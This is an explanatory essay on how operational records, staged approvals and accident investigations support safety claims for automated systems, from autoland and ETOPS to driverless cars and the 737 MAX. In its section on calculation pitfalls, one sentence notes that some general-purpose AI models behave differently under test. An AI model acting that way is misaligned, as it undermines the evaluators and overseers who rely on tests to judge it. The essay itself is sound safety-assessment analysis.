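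Zhao and colleagues reply that the number need not come from history alone, since a relatively simple safeguard that engineers have verified by conventional methods could justify much of the confidence. This is reasonable where such a safeguard exists and covers the main dangers, but much less convincing for a learned function that has to be right without one. The method seems useful mainly because it exposes the starting belief to criticism. It cannot make a weak belief strong, and in this example no distance driven would support a claim that the cars are better than the developer's goal.

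Choosing conservative probabilities is also difficult, because those least favourable for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, may be too favourable for another, such as what the average failure rate is. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses them may get an optimistic answer while believing it to be cautious.

### How the calculation can go wrong

These figures all hold only if the system stays the same, the hours represent its future use, someone notices every failure, and each unit's hours add separate evidence.

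Testing in unrepresentative conditions is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100 hours of icing and never in dry air. Its manufacturer tests it for 30,000 hours in a desert, sees no failures, and claims a rate of no more than one in 10,000 hours. An airline that spends 5% of its flying time in icing would then see a failure every 2,000 hours, five times the claimed limit. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, describes a similar error in comparisons of driverless cars in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Some general-purpose AI models are also harder to assess because they behave differently under test.

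The bound on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the share of failures that operators detect. If they detect only one in ten, a clean record of *n* hours supports a bound of 30/*n*, not 3/*n*. Detection can be difficult because, when a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether the car needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that give the number of a monitor's failures but not whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

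Adding up hours across a fleet assumes that each hour is an independent trial, but copies of the same software share the same faults. Suppose a counter in a flight computer overflows after 200 days of continuous power. If 10,000 computers each run for 100 days, they accumulate 24 million hours without a failure, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in eight million per hour. If operators leave them all switched on, every one will fail on day 200. The bound also assumes a constant failure rate, but here the risk depends on how long each computer has been running.

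Doubts about independence can make a very long record less persuasive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who suspects that one test's result may influence the next. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence eventually starts to fall. A reliable system would produce a clean run, but so would tests that keep repeating the same easy conditions, and a longer run gives more weight to the second explanation.

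### What an update does to the record

Software companies change their products often. Suppose the 10,000 aircraft have flown for ten years without a certain failure. Their 300 million hours support a bound of 10⁻⁸ per hour on the rate of that failure. The manufacturer then installs a new software version, which has no flight hours. If only the new version's record counts, a month of flying without the failure gives 2.5 million hours and a bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 120 times weaker. If the manufacturer issued an update every month, the bound would never get stronger than that.

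*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this strict view, accepting tests as support for a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. A natural objection is that most of a proven autopilot's record should carry over when the change is small, such as a spelling correction in a warning message.

How much of the evidence carries over to a new version depends on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues returned to the cars that had driven 69 million miles without a death, and supposed that the developer had updated them. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the cars need no further testing. With 99% confidence they need 19 million more miles, and with 80% they need 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor began with 90% confidence that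 the old version met the developer's goal, and holds only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

Beyond a certain point, each extra failure-free mile on the old version increases the testing that the new one needs. This is because, in the least favourable case, an extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

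More recent work supports giving earlier evidence partial credit when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from winter replace about 120 from summer. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about summer. The paper leaves software updates for future work. Those seem harder, since weather records can support a judgement about the seasons but no similar statistics exist for a new piece of code.

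A small change to the code may also have a large effect, like the single wrong word in the spoiler logic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do. Suppose one update in 1,000 introduces a fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. The average failure rate just after an update would be at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the bound from the old record. More flying with the old version would not have reduced this rate.

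Engineers have a good case for carrying over most of a failure-free record after a change if they can show that the change is confined to one part, that this part cannot disturb the others, and that they have repeated the relevant tests. Conventional design assurance can often supply this evidence through traceability and configuration control. The case is much weaker for a retrained neural network, because retraining may alter every weight and leave no part unchanged. An assessor could compare the old and new networks on a large set of test pictures, but would then be relying more on the pictures than on the old record.

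A manufacturer can also limit the harm by installing an update on a few aircraft first. Fifty aircraft would fly 30,000 hours in about ten weeks, which gives a 95% chance of exposing a fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. A fault that causes one every ten million hours would have less than a 1% chance of causing a failure during the same trial.

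## Authority extended in stages: automatic landing and long flights on two engines

By December 1962 a British automatic landing system had made more than 10,000 safe landings, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. If none had failed, the 3/n bound would support a claim of at most one failure in about 3,300 landings. The regulator wanted no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, and showing that would take 30 million landings without one. The developers therefore needed other evidence, and they introduced the system in stages, starting in weather where the pilots could easily land without it.

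### The Blind Landing Experimental Unit

During the Second World War, bombers returning to Britain sometimes found every airfield covered in fog. In 1945 the government began setting up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to solve the problem. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, described the unit's work as a long-term effort and expected the radio beams then planned for civil airports to make bad-weather landings easier in the meantime.

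Those beams could guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or climb away. For the rest of the descent, BLEU laid a mile of cable along each side of the runway and fitted aircraft with detectors that sensed the cables' magnetic field. It also developed a radio altimeter that could distinguish heights two feet apart. The unit demonstrated the complete system in 1950. Many airports had no room for the cables, but by the early 1960s better beam transmitters had made the cables unnecessary.

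American officials preferred to give pilots better instruments and let them land the aircraft themselves. In 1961 the FAA sent an airliner to BLEU's base at Bedford to try the automatic system, and the results changed the agency's mind.

By then, BLEU had strong evidence that its system was accurate. In *Blind Landing*, Charnley reported that it performed much better than pilots landing by hand in good visibility. Charnley ran the unit, so he was not a neutral source, but touchdown points are easy to measure. He saw safety and reliability as the remaining problem. The system had only one channel, so a single fault close to the ground could cause a crash.

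### One accident in ten million landings

The Air Registration Board, which then certified British aircraft, set the target of one fatal accident in ten million landings. The usual explanation is that pilots were having roughly one in a million, and the board wanted automatic landing to be ten times safer. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), which reports a speech by a later head of BLEU, describes the target as "a higher level than yet attained".

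Lord Braye, who was impatient with fog delays, suggested a much looser standard. He told the House of Lords that the equipment should be "at least 97 per cent. fool-proof" before it carried passengers (Hansard, 1965). That would allow three failures in 100 landings, a rate 300,000 times the board's limit on fatal accidents.

An earlier edition of EASA's European rules set a more modest standard, requiring only that automatic landing be as safe as a pilot. But it also barred manufacturers from adjusting their figures for how rarely airlines would use the system. Without that restriction, if one landing in 100 were automatic, a manufacturer could have accepted a system 100 times as dangerous as a pilot and claimed that it only doubled the overall risk. The passengers on the automatic landings would have carried all of the extra risk.

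The target changed how authorities wrote rules. Older rules specified what designers had to build, down to the guards on chain sprockets. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) credits automatic landing with making probability central to certification in the early 1960s. Authorities set a level of safety and left designers to show that they had reached it. The details took years to settle. *Autolanding and Safety* (Mayes) explained that the board's requirements for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts because the board did not want to invent arbitrary rules for such a new operation. EASA is now in much the same position with machine-learned components.

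A target for equipment also covers only part of the risk. In 1960, R. W. Howard co-wrote a paper for the board on how reliable automatic landing equipment had to be. In *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*, Howard (1992) observed that the fatal accident rate of large jets had hardly changed for more than 15 years. He wanted numerical targets for the whole air transport system, including air traffic control and airline operations, because authorities were still assessing each part separately.

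### Three channels

A single channel was not reliable enough for automatic landing. Suppose a channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is fatal only in the last 30 seconds of a landing. The chance of a fatal failure is then about eight in a million landings, or 83 times the limit. With three channels, any two of which can outvote the third, two would have to fail in the same 30 seconds. If the failures are independent, the chance falls to about two in ten billion.

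The Trident, a three-engined jet built for British European Airways, used this arrangement. Each channel produced its own physical movement, and if one disagreed, the other two overpowered and disconnected it. At first the system also disconnected healthy channels, because three sets of equipment never agree exactly. Engineers solved this by allowing a controlled amount of slack before a disagreement triggered a disconnection. Too much slack would have let a real fault through, so the allowance needed its own safety argument. The larger VC10 used two channels, each with its own monitor, and Concorde later used the same design.

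### The Trident and the Caravelle

On 10 June 1965 a Trident from Paris landed at Heathrow with 80 passengers. Farnborough Air Sciences Trust's *Hawker Siddeley Trident 3 G-AWZI* calls this the first automatic landing by an airliner in scheduled passenger service, and many histories agree. A report from the following month, *Ear-to-ground* (1965), more precisely calls the landing an "Autoflare" and states that the board had approved a duplex (two-channel) system for this purpose a week earlier.

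In an autoflare landing, the autopilot controlled only the aircraft's pitch, raising the nose before touchdown, while a pilot kept the aircraft lined up with the runway by hand. Crews used autoflare only after they could see the runway properly, so they could disconnect the autopilot at the first sign of trouble and land normally. As confidence in the beams grew, crews left the autopilot in control of more of the landing, for longer.

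The government had planned further stages. In February 1965 Lord Beswick told Parliament that the full system should be available by 1967 for use in good visibility and down to the existing weather limits, partly to establish "the complete confidence of the pilots". He hoped it would operate in fog by the end of the decade. In November the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, said that a completely automatic system needed more research before certification, and that the Trident's equipment was used only within certain visibility limits (Hansard, 1965).

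Those limits were about to become international categories. The original definitions, with the dates on which the Trident qualified for the lower two, were:

| Category | Lowest height at which the pilot must see the runway | Visibility along the runway | Trident approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 800 metres | – |
| II | 100 feet | 400 metres | February 1968 |
| III | Below 100 feet, or no such height | Below 400 metres | May 1972 |

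The French Caravelle received Category III certification in December 1968, more than three years before the Trident. Both aircraft can be called first, because the Trident made the first landings with passengers in which an autopilot controlled the flare, and the Caravelle was the first airliner certified to land automatically in thick fog.

MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates the first genuinely blind landing to 4 November 1966, while other accounts put it in 1964. Both dates are well before the Trident was approved for Category III, so the landing could not have been part of normal fog operations.

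Seven years passed between the first autoflare with passengers and permission to land in Category III fog. By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even if none had gone wrong, that record would only support a claim that the failure rate was below about one in 17,000 landings. Introducing automatic landing in stages gave pilots practice and exposed minor problems, but the case for a failure rate of one in ten million still depended on analysis of the equipment.

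An airport could not make good use of blind landing until pilots could find their way off the runway in fog and rescuers could locate a crashed aircraft. Lord Beswick mentioned a Viscount airliner that had crashed in fog at London Airport, where the fire engines had difficulty finding it.

### Evidence for a new aircraft type

Manufacturers now rely on simulation for most of the evidence about touchdown. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets the same touchdown limits as the FAA, each with an average probability of one in a million. It also has a second test, in which one condition stays at its worst permitted value while the rest vary. The aircraft may then exceed a limit no more than once in 100,000 landings. (Wind has its own adjustment.)

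The second test is needed because an average can hide a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place at the heaviest permitted weight, and the aircraft touches down too far along the runway in one of every 2,000 such landings. These cases add only one long landing in two million to the average, which is within the limit. But at the heaviest weight, the aircraft lands long 50 times as often as the second test allows.

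Counting failures in a simulator would require three million clean landings to support a failure rate of one in a million. Engineers can use fewer, typically many thousands, by measuring how widely the touchdown points spread and extrapolating to the rare large errors. For example, if an aircraft's outer wheels are 20 feet from its centreline, the aircraft can be 50 feet to one side of the runway's centreline before the wheels pass the 70-foot limit. If these sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 10.2 feet, they exceed 50 feet once in a million landings.

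Extrapolating from test landings is very sensitive to small errors in the measured standard deviation. A sample of 100 landings measures it to within about 14% either way. If the true value were 11.6 feet instead of 10.2, the wheels would pass the limit about 17 times in a million. Real errors also may not follow a normal distribution so far from the average, because a rare gust or a bent radio beam can produce a miss that ordinary landings would not predict. A simulation can include gusts and bent beams on purpose, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from test flights alone.

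Flight tests then check the simulation. EASA notes that programmes have typically used 100 landings. The tests should reach the steady wind limit that the manufacturer wants to claim. If the wind doesn't get that strong during testing, EASA may accept at least four landings in winds of 80% or more of the limit, provided that they match the simulation and leave comfortable margins. Pilots also make some landings at the wrong speed, such as 5 knots too slow or 10 too fast, to check that a likely error is not hazardous.

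EASA limits how far a manufacturer can extrapolate from flight tests to higher airports, where thinner air makes an aircraft land faster. Combined with simulation, flight tests at sea level can support landings at airports up to 5,500 feet. Tests at 5,000 feet can support landings up to 8,000 feet, but tests at 9,000 feet can support landings only up to 10,000 feet. At 11,000 feet, simulation does not count, and the manufacturer has to conduct flight tests at that altitude.

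### Evidence from the airline

Under its guidance, the FAA has typically asked an airline introducing an aircraft type to Category III to make about 100 successful automatic landings before operational approval. The airline makes these landings in ordinary service, in weather clear enough for the crew to take over. Airlines new to Category III also usually start with a higher visibility limit, and for the first year they send the FAA monthly summaries that list unsatisfactory approaches and their causes.

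By the 3/n bound, 100 landings without a failure support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, the same as Lord Braye's standard. That is too few landings to test the one-in-a-million touchdown limits, but they can expose more frequent problems, such as a maintenance department that sets up the equipment badly, a runway whose guidance beam bends, or crews who disconnect the autopilot too early. These problems are specific to an airline and its routes, so the manufacturer could not have found them.

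### Longer flights on two engines

Regulators used a similar approach for twin-engined airliners crossing oceans. From 1953, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine. To cross the Atlantic, airlines had to fly them on indirect routes or use larger aircraft.

Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. In 1985 the FAA began allowing diversions of up to 120 minutes under a scheme called ETOPS, and a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris that February. The FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before it could use 120 minutes, and another year at 120 before it could use 180.

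The present US rules tie the permitted time to the rate at which engines of that type shut down in flight, counted across every airline in the world:

| Maximum diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | One shutdown per | Double shutdowns per flight hour, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer | 20,000 engine-hours | 10 in a billion |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 50,000 engine-hours | 2.4 in a billion |
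| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | 100,000 engine-hours | 1.1 in a billion (at 330 minutes) |

The last column is a rough calculation for an aircraft that is always as far as possible from an airport. Either engine may stop first, and the other must then last for the whole diversion. At the 180-minute limit, this gives 2 × (2 × 10⁻⁵)² × 3, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the diversion time only doubles it. More reliable engines could therefore allow longer diversions and still reduce the risk.

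Regulators can use service experience for ETOPS in a way they could not for automatic landing, because single engine shutdowns are common enough to count and usually harmless. They can learn from each shutdown without waiting for an aircraft to lose both engines. The FAA normally asks for 250,000 engine-hours before it approves an aircraft and engine on their service record. Over those hours, an engine at the maximum shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute ETOPS would have about 12 shutdowns, and one at the 180-minute limit would have five. That is enough to distinguish a fairly good engine from a bad one, though not to measure the rate precisely.

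The calculation still depends on the two engines failing independently, which shutdown counts cannot establish. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can cause both to fail, so the rules restrict airlines from having one person do the same work on both. Contaminated fuel can also reach both engines.

### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted the 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service, before it had a service record. The FAA agreed to consider design and test evidence instead. Boeing and the engine makers studied what had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft and showed how the new design avoided each cause. They ran an engine on the ground through 3,000 simulated flights, and flew a test aircraft through 1,000 flights as an airline would, including long diversions on one engine. The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995.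 United Airlines put it into service eight days later.

The tests were far too short to demonstrate the required shutdown rate. By the 3/n bound, showing that the rate is at most one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours takes 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. Even if all 1,000 test flights had lasted five hours, the two engines would have accumulated only 10,000 engine-hours, which without a shutdown would support only a limit 15 times as high. The FAA therefore also had to rely on Boeing's analysis of past failures and on the record of the older engines from which this one was derived.

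European authorities were more cautious than the FAA. They initially allowed 120 minutes and wanted a year of service before extending it to 180. Their position seems easier to defend on statistical grounds, but the FAA's had some merit. A new design can remove a known weakness that an older one with a long record may still have. The cyclic tests were also good at finding early wear and assembly errors, which are among the more likely problems in a new engine.

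The 777's later safety record does not settle the dispute. Suppose its engines had shut down ten times as often as the limit allowed. By the calculation above, an aircraft would have lost both engines to independent failures only about once in four million flight hours, so the first few years would probably have passed without a double failure. But the fleet would have had about 20 shutdowns in its first 50,000 flight hours instead of two. The FAA would have noticed that quickly and could have reduced the permitted diversion time. The early approval was defensible partly because the FAA could correct a mistake before it was likely to kill anyone.

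In January 2008, a British Airways 777 approaching Heathrow lost thrust from both engines at once because ice in the fuel system restricted the fuel flow. It landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. The long record of single-engine shutdowns had not indicated this risk.

### An automatic landing for emergencies

Garmin, an American avionics company, introduced an automatic landing system for small aircraft in 2019. The FAA first certified it in 2020 and had certified it on three aircraft types by March 2021, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2021). The system is for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there using satellite navigation, makes radio calls, lands and stops the aircraft.

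An airliner in fog can divert to a clear airport, so automatic landing has to be extremely safe to be worth using. But if the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the alternative is usually a landing by an untrained passenger. If the system would succeed nine times in ten and the passenger only once, the system would fall far below the standard for an airliner but still save most of the people who needed it. Strict standards still apply to failures when the pilot is healthy, because an unwanted activation could endanger an otherwise normal flight.

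Garmin's Autoland system had its first emergency use on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system "was activated". Garmin confirmed the landing, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

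Early reports suggested that the crew had been incapacitated. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, denied this, saying that the two pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). There were no passengers. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

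The landing is good evidence that the system can complete a real emergency flight, but one success gives almost no information about how often it would fail. The system was also built for a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot, when nobody aboard could take over. On this flight, two capable pilots were watching and could have done so, much like the crews of the early Tridents.

### Moving to the next stage

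Experience from one stage is useful only if it applies to the next. The Trident's landings in clear weather were relevant to fog because its autopilot relied on radio beams and altimeters, which work in much the same way whether or not the pilot can see. If a system uses a camera to find the runway, fog changes its input. Its developers would need test landings in progressively thicker fog, with another means of guidance available.

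An authority also needs to be able to withdraw a permission after granting it. In April 2018 the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, after compressor blades had cracked. When one engine stops, the other has to work harder, and the FAA was concerned that this would make damaged blades in the remaining engine more likely to break. The two engine failures would therefore not have been independent.

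Airlines could keep flying those aircraft on routes closer to airports, though they had to make some detours and cancel some services. The FAA could narrow the approval instead of leaving it alone or grounding the fleet, which made it easier to act on a worrying pattern before it had proof of danger. California's staged permits for driverless cars give its regulators a similar option.

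## Accidents and incident reports as evidence

In 2025, Western-built jet airliners made about 35 million flights and had three fatal accidents, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026). Chance has a large effect on a single year's count. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) gives no fatal accidents for 2023 and four for 2024. Airbus therefore averages over ten years, and it groups jets into four generations by technology:

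| Generation | From | Main new technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights, latest ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials | Comet, Caravelle, Trident | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, early 747s | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers | Boeing 757, 737s from the 1980s on | 0.14 |
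| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 |

Flight computers with envelope protection resist commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, such as by flying so slowly that the wings stall. The protection is mainly meant to prevent loss of control in flight, the largest cause of fatal accidents over the past 20 years. Airbus puts the rate of these accidents 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft, with none in the fourth generation in the last decade.

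This difference is too large to be luck. At the third generation's recent rate, 100 million flights would include about six fatal losses of control. The newer jets made more flights than that in the decade without one. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from fly-by-wire.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives figures for individual aircraft types. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

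| Aircraft | Envelope protection | Hull losses | Of these, fatal | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, -400, -500 | No | 68 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | No | 23 | 11 | 0.08 |
| A320 family (original) | Yes | 32 | 14 | 0.07 |
| A320neo family | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | No | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |

The 737-600 to -900 series lacks envelope protection, yet its accident rate is almost the same as the original A320 family's and less than a third of that of earlier 737s. These figures cover accidents of every kind, so fly-by-wire may still have prevented many losses of control. But engines also became more reliable, crews trained to work together better, and 99% of flights now carry terrain warning systems. Older aircraft also tend to fly for different airlines and on different routes. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with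 a notable part of the improvement.

The way analysts classify accidents also affects the comparison. Airbus leaves accidents caused mainly by a system failure out of its loss-of-control category, so its figures for that category might omit a crash caused by faulty fly-by-wire. Airbus also places the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in the third generation. Neither manufacturer counts the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because it had no official classification when they published. The airline association IATA includes that crash in its count of eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, which covers a wider range of aircraft, as reported in newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

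Even the 737 MAX's accident record would not have been conclusive statistical evidence that the original design was unsafe. Boeing's figures imply that the MAX had made about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025. At the previous 737's accident rate, the chance of two or more fatal hull losses in that many flights would be roughly 12%. Investigators made the case against the original design by working out how the two aircraft had crashed.

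### From a failure to a correction

An airliner carries one recorder for cockpit sound and another for data such as altitude, control positions and warnings. Investigators can use the recordings to compare what a sensor measured, what a computer commanded and what the pilots did. If a sensor gives a wrong value and the computer responds exactly as required, the recordings can show that the requirement itself was faulty, which testing against that requirement would have missed.

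Under international rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Investigators must be independent of the regulator because its approval of the design may have contributed to the accident. They can recommend changes but usually cannot order them.

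Many useful warnings come from flights on which nobody was hurt. In December 1974, a misunderstanding about when to descend led a TWA airliner to hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

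In 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such warnings from across the industry. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe a mistake or hazard to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert the people who can fix the problem. The FAA pays for the system but does not use the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

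Because reporting is voluntary, these reports cannot show how often something happens. If the number of reports doubles, a fault might have spread, or pilots might have just read about it in the news. After the first 737 MAX crash, some American pilots reported that the aircraft's nose had dropped soon after they engaged the autopilot. The system implicated in the crash works only with the autopilot off, so these pilots were probably describing another problem.

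Once a regulator decides that a design is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or change how it is operated. New procedures are quicker to introduce than new parts, but crews may not follow them. After a Greek-Cypriot Boeing 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later saw an airline crew leave their masks off when the warning sounded. In 2008 the FAA added a compulsory briefing before the day's first flight. This case appears in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up after the MAX crashes.

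### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its flight computers with measurements, including the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, and two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reported that the sudden drop injured 119 people.

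The other two units were working normally, so the computers had enough information to reject the false values. When they detected a spike, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as that time ran out, they could accept it as genuine. On this flight they accepted one and calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The envelope protection, which exists to prevent loss of control, then pushed the nose down.

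The unit's manufacturer had not identified data spikes in its failure analysis, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. Australian Aviation reported that investigators tried to reproduce the spikes and flew near a naval radio station to see whether its transmissions were responsible. After more than three years, investigators still did not know what had triggered the spikes.

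Airbus and the regulators could act without knowing what caused the spikes. Airbus soon gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit, and regulators made it compulsory. In December 2008 another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Its crew switched off the unit, and there was no upset. Airbus then rewrote the algorithm to tolerate spikes whatever their cause.

Aircraft with this design had flown about 28 million hours, and this was the only such upset. That is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition. But with only one event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above the limit. The accident revealed an error in the algorithm, but there were too few data to tell whether upsets were rare enough to meet the limit.

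### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. This software moves the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand.

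Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and the strong acceleration of a turn, and it could move the tailplane by at most about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case and removed the acceleration condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the tailplane has less effect at low speed.

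The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but at the time MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would activate again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had based its safety assessment on revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in revision D and certified the aircraft with revision E, but it considered high speed the critical case and did not update the assessment.

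### Four seconds

Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in normal flight and as hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. For the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an extreme manoeuvre at the time. The system could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

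If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rule against catastrophic single failures would have prevented it from relying on one sensor. Boeing chose lower classifications because it expected pilots to respond. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moves the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so the tailplane would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily correct. A full activation takes about nine seconds and moves the tailplane 2.5 degrees. Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because it assumed the pilot would undo each before the next.

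The panel could find no study that supported these times. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. It applied to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

Boeing also tested the pilots' response under unrealistically simple conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated MCAS moving the tailplane, but not the sensor failure that could cause this. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and can cause alerts about airspeed and altitude. A crew would therefore have to notice the tailplane moving among these warnings.

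The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could produce, and the FAA to check other airliners for the same assumption about pilot response. It also asked for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond, and for displays that help crews identify the most important of several alerts. These recommendations went further than the call for better flight testing described in Insurance Journal (2019).

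### Delegated approval

The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the MAX on its behalf. It initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans and later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS. Boeing's approval organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, though it did not object to delegation itself.

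The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the details were spread across many documents. In early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds, Boeing removed the system's description from the draft operating manual. The FAA specialists who decided how much training pilots needed were therefore not fully aware of what MCAS did. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that a panel had concluded Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

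### The two crashes

Indonesian investigators established that a mechanic had fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a repaired angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, on 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the tailplane and carried on to Jakarta. Their written report left out the stall warning and the tailplane's movement, so the mechanics had little chance of finding the fault.

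The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain countered it each time. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for crews on how to stop unwanted tailplane movement. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a permanent fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The panel later argued that after a fatal accident, the FAA should accept only 10% to 25% of the risk it normally tolerates while waiting for a fix.

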